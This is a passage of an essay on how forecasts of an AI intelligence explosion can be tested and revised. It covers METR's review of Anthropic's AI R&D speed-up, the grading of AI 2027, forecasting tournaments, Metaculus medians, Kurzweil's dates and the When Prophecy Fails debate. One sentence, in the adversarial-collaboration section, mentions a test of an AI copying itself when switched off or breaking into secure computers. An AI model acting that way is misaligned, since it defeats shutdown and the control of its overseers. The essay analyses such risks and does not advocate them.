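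The factor of two also shows how a precise criterion can fail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its August report, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR would not be surprised if the present speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, a range too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

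### Does the loop keep itself going?

An intelligence explosion requires AI's speedup of research to keep growing. If AI doubled the pace of research and the speedup then stayed at twofold, every milestone would arrive sooner, but progress would settle at the new pace.

In a simple economic model from Nordhaus, technical knowledge grows at a rate proportional to A^(β−1) × L^β, where A is the stock of knowledge, L is the amount of labour, and β measures the returns to research effort. A and L together determine how much the economy can put into research. With constant labour, growth speeds up if β is above 1 and slows down if β is below 1. Nordhaus says that economists have not taken the case above 1 seriously, because productivity has not accelerated and research usually has diminishing returns. The history of chips fits a β below 1, since each doubling took more researchers than the last.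 But people did that research, and AI systems that can be copied would also increase L.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next twelve months. It is not confident of this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

A later measurement would be more informative. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's report that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, and they consider a figure of 1.2 for May 2026. If the factor is still around 1.7 at the end of 2027, AI will have given research a single large speedup. If it has risen to 4 or 5, Good's scenario will look much more likely.

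The current figure already counts against some models of AI progress. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year. If METR's estimate is roughly right, people who took the intelligence explosion seriously had underestimated the speed-up.

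Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow the work down. Mowshowitz puts the chance of this somewhat below 50%. Their forecasts could be scored at the end of 2027, but the definition may make the outcome hard to judge. A company has such a system if it would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI, even if it could then employ the best researchers in the world. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to guess what it would choose.

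### Grading a whole scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group deliberately included many predictions that could turn out false. It graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

For each number, the graders compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the story. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

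The indicators varied a lot in how closely they matched the predictions. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI checked 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer might therefore not have reached 85%.

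The people who wrote the scenario also chose how to combine the results. They averaged the categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Combining the individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected these higher figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they thought would count for too much. To their credit, they chose the lower figures and published a spreadsheet of every result. Some of their other judgements are harder to check. They wrote that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but admitted that one long passage was already true when they published it.

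On the blog Second Thoughts, a critic and one of the scenario's authors also debated a very low score, 17%, for how much AI speeds up research. The author explained that the main change was in his group's estimate of the starting point. By early 2026, the group thought AI had helped much less in early 2025 than they had first assumed. Measuring progress from the original estimate can therefore make it look too small. For example, a hiker plans to climb from 1,000 to 1,200 metres and reaches 1,010, so she seems to have gained only 10 metres. If she really started at 800, she has climbed 210 metres, which is more than she planned.

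This indicator later moved the other way. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is about five months ahead of the story.

### How forecasting panels did

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared experts with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events of many kinds. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity that included some questions about AI benchmarks. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 9.7% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.815, more than three times the 0.25 that a 50% forecast scores. The institute's later panel may have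 the same problem, since the institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals, forecast how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

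| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
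| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmarks well but missed revenue by almost half, though the starting revenue figure they saw was several months out of date. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, scored her own forecasts on her blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. Her revenue error counts slightly against the claim that AI researchers overestimate AI's commercial importance.

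Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others, yet the two groups' forecasts scored about the same. The survey was therefore a good test of skill at predicting benchmarks, but it did little to test predictions of when such machines will arrive.

### When opponents choose the tests

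In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to design better tests. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Whether there will be a singularity is a different question, but it depends on many of the same issues, including how capable AI will become. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible.

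The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one point. They disagreed much less about whether AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

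The rules of probability prevent a single test from moving confident sceptics very far unless the result surprises them. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and thinks there is a 10% chance that some warning sign will appear by 2030. If the sign appears, she can't consistently raise her estimate above 1.2%, because 10% of any higher number would exceed the 0.12% she gave catastrophe overall. If she had given the sign only a 1% chance, its appearance could raise her estimate to as much as 12%. So the most useful tests are events that one side considers nearly impossible and the other considers quite likely.

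Even careful opponents can struggle to write clear criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report could not tell whether one test required an AI system only to start new copies of itself when someone switched one off, or to break into secure private computers and run there. The second task is much harder for systems that need specialised hardware. But the institute has published every participant's conditional forecasts in *adversarial-collab*, so in 2030 anyone will be able to see which participants should have changed their minds, and by how much.

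### Early success and the final event

The main weakness of all these tests is that a theory can pass them and still be wrong about the singularity. Epoch AI points out that the research problems in RE-Bench have quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. The best system now scores above the human experts' baseline, but this does not mean AI can do the experts' jobs.

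People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they imply for later progress. Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*, expects AGI within years, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects it to take decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how closely they think benchmark scores track real progress towards AGI, so another year of rising scores would do little to settle their disagreement.

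Even a long run of successful predictions can provide little evidence. Suppose someone who expects an intelligence explosion gives each of ten milestones a 90% chance, and someone who expects AI to stall a little above human level gives each an 80% chance. If the milestones are independent and all ten happen, the evidence favours the explosion by a factor of (0.9 ÷ 0.8)^10, or about 3.2, which is close to what Kopec's analyst got from a single election with three voters.

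*Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts in this way. It judges several near-term claims but leaves open the claim that AI would do an AI researcher's work by 2027, because no AI had been shown to carry out research autonomously from start to finish. It marks the intelligence explosion, which Aschenbrenner predicted for between 2027 and 2029, as "pending".

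## When is changing a forecast learning, and when is it an excuse?

A careful forecaster sometimes has to move her date later simply because the predicted event hasn't happened yet. Critics often treat a postponed date as an admission of failure, and they have some reason to, since some preachers keep postponing their predicted date for the end of the world.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of a singularity within forty years, spread evenly at 2% a year, and a 20% chance that it never happens. Her median date is year 25, because the chance of a singularity by then is 25 × 2% = 50%.

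Ten years pass without a singularity. That eliminates the 20% she had put on those years, leaving 60% for the next thirty years and 20% for never. Her probability that it ever happens is now 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. Her new median is the point by which half of the remaining 80%, or 40%, has accumulated. That takes twenty more years, so the median falls in year 30.

| Years waited | Chance that it ever happens | Median date | Years still to wait |
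|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | Year 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 75% | Year 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 67% | Year 35 | 15 |
| 30 | 50% | Year 40 | 10 |

She has postponed the singularity three times without making a mistake, but each time the remaining wait gets shorter. A forecaster who always puts the event twenty years away must think it has the same chance of happening every year, about 3.4%, however long she has waited. That is reasonable for a lottery win, but odd for someone who thinks steady progress in computing is bringing the event closer.

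The forecaster also needs a reason to keep her date the same. After ten quiet years, the chance that the singularity comes by year 25 has fallen from 50% to 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. To bring it back to 50% and keep her date, she needs evidence that is about 1.7 times as likely if the singularity comes by year 25 as if it comes later or never. A forecaster who had put almost all her probability on years 24 to 26 from the start could keep her date without such evidence, because she expected ten quiet years.

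Her probabilities should not drift in a direction that she can foresee. In the table, the chance that the singularity ever happens falls every decade because each figure assumes that it has not yet come. At the start there was also a 20% chance that it would come in the first ten years, which would have raised the figure to 100%. Her expected probability after ten years is therefore 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100% = 80%, the same as her starting figure. If she says 40% today and expects to say 60% next year whatever happens, she is ignoring a reason she already has to say 60%.

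Most recent changes to AGI forecasts have been towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report this shift over five years in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Forecasters may have been slow to use what they knew, or one large surprise may have reached them all at once, since they all read the same news.

Waiting doesn't always make a forecaster more certain. A reader asked Kokotajlo's group whether another year of data should narrow their uncertainty about when AI will take over coding. The group replied that it should on average, but that evidence for a later date could widen their uncertainty by spreading the probability over more years.

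### Four tests

A town council that forecast that half of its cars would be electric by 2035 might find in 2031 that only 15% are, and move the date to 2040. Residents can check four things before they accept the change. The old forecast should stay on record so that they can count the misses. The council should name the evidence that changed its mind, such as chargers costing twice as much as expected. It should not have changed which cars it counts. And it should be possible to prove the new forecast wrong, as it would be if fewer than half of the cars were electric by 2040.

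The council would be making excuses if it deleted the old press release, started counting hybrids as electric cars, or announced that electric cars would arrive when the town was ready for them. It can have good reasons to change a definition, for instance if the government stops publishing the figures. It should then explain the change and, if it can, also report the result under the old definition.

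A forecast that fails these tests may still be right. They show only whether the forecaster has learned something that other people can examine.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel kept the dates from his 2005 book, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. His publisher had first scheduled the sequel for 2021, before ChatGPT came out.

Kurzweil never expected a singularity in 2010 or 2020, so its absence then gave him no reason to change his forecast. But volunteers judged most of his predictions for 2019 false, which is a reason to postpone his dates, and language models improved faster than most people expected, which is a reason to bring AI forward. These could cancel out, but it would be a coincidence if they did so for both dates, because his 2029 date for human-level AI depends mainly on software, while his 2045 date for the singularity depends mainly on machines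 in the brain's capillaries, which nobody is close to building. We would expect the gap between the dates to have grown, but it is still sixteen years.

More likely, he derives 2045 from a curve of computing power. As long as computing power follows that curve, the date stays the same, whatever happens to nanobots. This is consistent, but it means much of the evidence about the merger can't affect his forecast of it.

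Kurzweil has also changed his forecast for AI. The date is still 2029, but his criterion is now harder to meet than the Turing test, so he has in effect brought human-level AI forward. The change is hardly an excuse, since it makes his forecast easier to refute. But he can't claim to have kept the same forecast since 2005, except in his bet with Kapor, which still uses the old criterion.

Forecasters who revise often have not always done better. Metaculus users have changed their date for a "weakly general" AI many times. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, they once expected it in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had in early 2020. January 2026 has passed, and their original date, around 2051, now looks much too late. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 lies between the two.

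### An automated coder, a year and a half sooner

The *AI 2027* team revises its forecasts in public. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The timeline was never the whole group's forecast. The group's model at the time gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected that the model contained mistakes nobody had found.

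In January 2026, after news articles about their changes of mind, the group published the history of their dates in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. An important milestone in their forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

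Part of the reason was new data. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements and tested more models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The forecasters had thought the horizon was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half.

Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the required task length by three removes about 1.6 doublings, which is a little over six months if each doubling takes four months, and almost nine if each takes five and a half. If the doubling time stays constant, this change accounts for roughly a third to a half of the 18 months by which his date moved. It accounts for less if the doublings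 speed up, as the group expects.

Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, and the update mentions no lower bar for Lifland. The new data could therefore have moved Kokotajlo's date a good deal even without a lower bar. However, a faster trend saves more time for someone who thinks there is further to go.

When Kokotajlo lowered the bar, he changed his estimate of the time horizon METR would measure when an automated coder arrived, but kept his definition of an automated coder. His evidence was his own impression of Opus 4.6, which nobody else can check. He may also have counted the model twice, since it had already led him to shorten his estimate of the doubling time. It would help to know whether he would have raised the bar if Opus 4.6 had disappointed him.

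In August, Lifland and colleagues reduced their reliance on METR's horizons. They now give most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

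This forecast can start to fail long before then. On Kokotajlo's figures, the uplift should be 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. But nobody knows what the uplift is today. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees put it at 4 in an April survey. The same calculation gives the spring of 2029 if it starts from 1.2 and the autumn of 2027 if it starts from 4.

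Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

On the whole, their revisions do well on the four tests. They publish charts of their forecasts going back to 2021, list their reasons, and have moved their dates both earlier and later. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the new dates lay between the original ones and those of late 2025. In August, however, they dropped some older predictions from their grading of *AI 2027*, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

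They made a bigger change to the forecast itself, whose dates now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Until August, they had not decided whether the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing the work down, and members of the group assumed different things. The new condition makes the forecast clearer, but it also gives them an excuse if the forecast is wrong. Companies paused some training in 2026, so if there is no automated coder in 2029, the group could say that the condition was not met. They should say in advance how long a pause would have to be to excuse a miss.

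### Why Metaculus moved the other way

In January 2020, a user called Anthony posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* on Metaculus. Starting in the summer of 2025, the median answer moved later for most of a year, even though AI systems' benchmark scores kept improving. It then jumped back.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
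|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Much of the delay is what we should expect when time passes and the system hasn't arrived. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If we spread the probability evenly between those dates, about a third of it fell before June 2026. Ruling out the dates that had passed should have moved the median to about May 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so over the whole period forecasters seem to have become more optimistic about the remaining time, even though they postponed the date.

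The passage of time alone does not explain every change in the forecast. Between the end of August and the end of October 2025, the median moved by six months although only two had passed, which suggests that evidence against the earlier forecast also contributed.

The resolution criteria help explain why the dates that held a third of the probability passed without the question resolving. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the question's original form, requires a single system to do four things. It must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots. It must score at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. It must do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams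 in its training data. It must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

Better AI does not necessarily bring these results closer. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more than ten SAT exams, so a company might have to train a special model just to qualify. The Loebner Prize is not a useful measure. Metaculus eventually resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "ambiguous". *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) rates the Turing test as the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent, a judge who tries to expose the machine. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* blames the Atari game and the demand for a single system, and says the question seems "resolved in spirit".

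The site's other question, about a more demanding "general" AI, supports this explanation. Between October 2025 and June 2026, its median moved four months earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved eight months later. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI, both should have moved later. Waiting alone should also have moved the general AI median less, because in October 2025 forecasters gave only a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before October 2028.

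But the criteria can't explain the whole pattern. They did not change in the summer of 2026, yet by October the median for weakly general AI had moved more than nine months earlier. A quarter of the probability lay before 23 September, which had already passed. This can make sense because the rules backdate the answer to the day when someone first publicly described the successful system. Some forecasters may think that such a system already exists and that nobody has recognised it. Others may not have updated their answers. The backdating rule also makes the waiting calculation less exact, because forecasters did not have to rule out every month that passed.

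Metaculus keeps its old forecasts and its definition, and its dates can turn out to be wrong. It does worst at naming the evidence, because a median doesn't show the reasons behind the forecasts it combines. In October 2025, the two user-suggested "key factors" with the most votes on the site were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

### Do believers harden when a prophecy fails?

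Some critics say that if 2045 passes without a singularity, believers will only become more committed instead of learning from the failure. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from aliens. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

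Neither came. Early that morning, Martin announced a new message: the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who have given up jobs and reputations for a prophecy find it hard to admit that it was false, and it helps if they can persuade others that it was true.

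*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group recruited for months before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's closest followers, had published her prophecy in a magazine, and Martin had been trying to convert local high-school students. The book itself counts only eight of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan as heavily committed. The group broke up after the prophecy failed. In 1955, Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings never defend the prophecy.

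The researchers also helped produce the behaviour they reported. One observer faked messages from aliens, and Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he criticised Martin's first explanation and walked out, and she despaired. After he came back and declared his doubts were gone, she wrote the message about the light.

Kelly argues one side, and his evidence is a little more mixed than his conclusion. He accepts that members acted for several days as if they still believed, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted. SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes the news site The Debrief, which reports that not everyone thinks Kelly has overturned the older research. Evidence for cognitive dissonance also comes from laboratory experiments, which his archival work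 does not address.

But other studies of failed prophecies mostly agree with him about recruitment. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not start seeking converts after its predicted apocalypse didn't happen, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their failed dates. Scholars disagree more about whether such groups survive. Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that times of testing tend to strengthen them. Kelly replies that two of Melton's five examples broke up at once and a third lost many members. He adds that surviving groups are easier to find and study.

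So the book is not usable evidence that a failed date makes believers more committed. It still supports a narrower claim, that Martin and the Laugheads dropped the prophecy about December 1954 but kept believing in aliens who send messages. Melton's article opens with a message that Martin issued in 1985, under the name the book had given her. As Melton quotes it, the message warns of winds, fires and floods but gives no date.

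Believers in the singularity could do the same, by dropping the 2045 date but still expecting a singularity some day. Kurzweil's defence of his predictions for 2009 shows that a forecaster can judge himself generously after a deadline, but it is little evidence of how his readers will react. Researchers could find out more by surveying believers before the end of 2029 and again a year later, preferably as outside observers.
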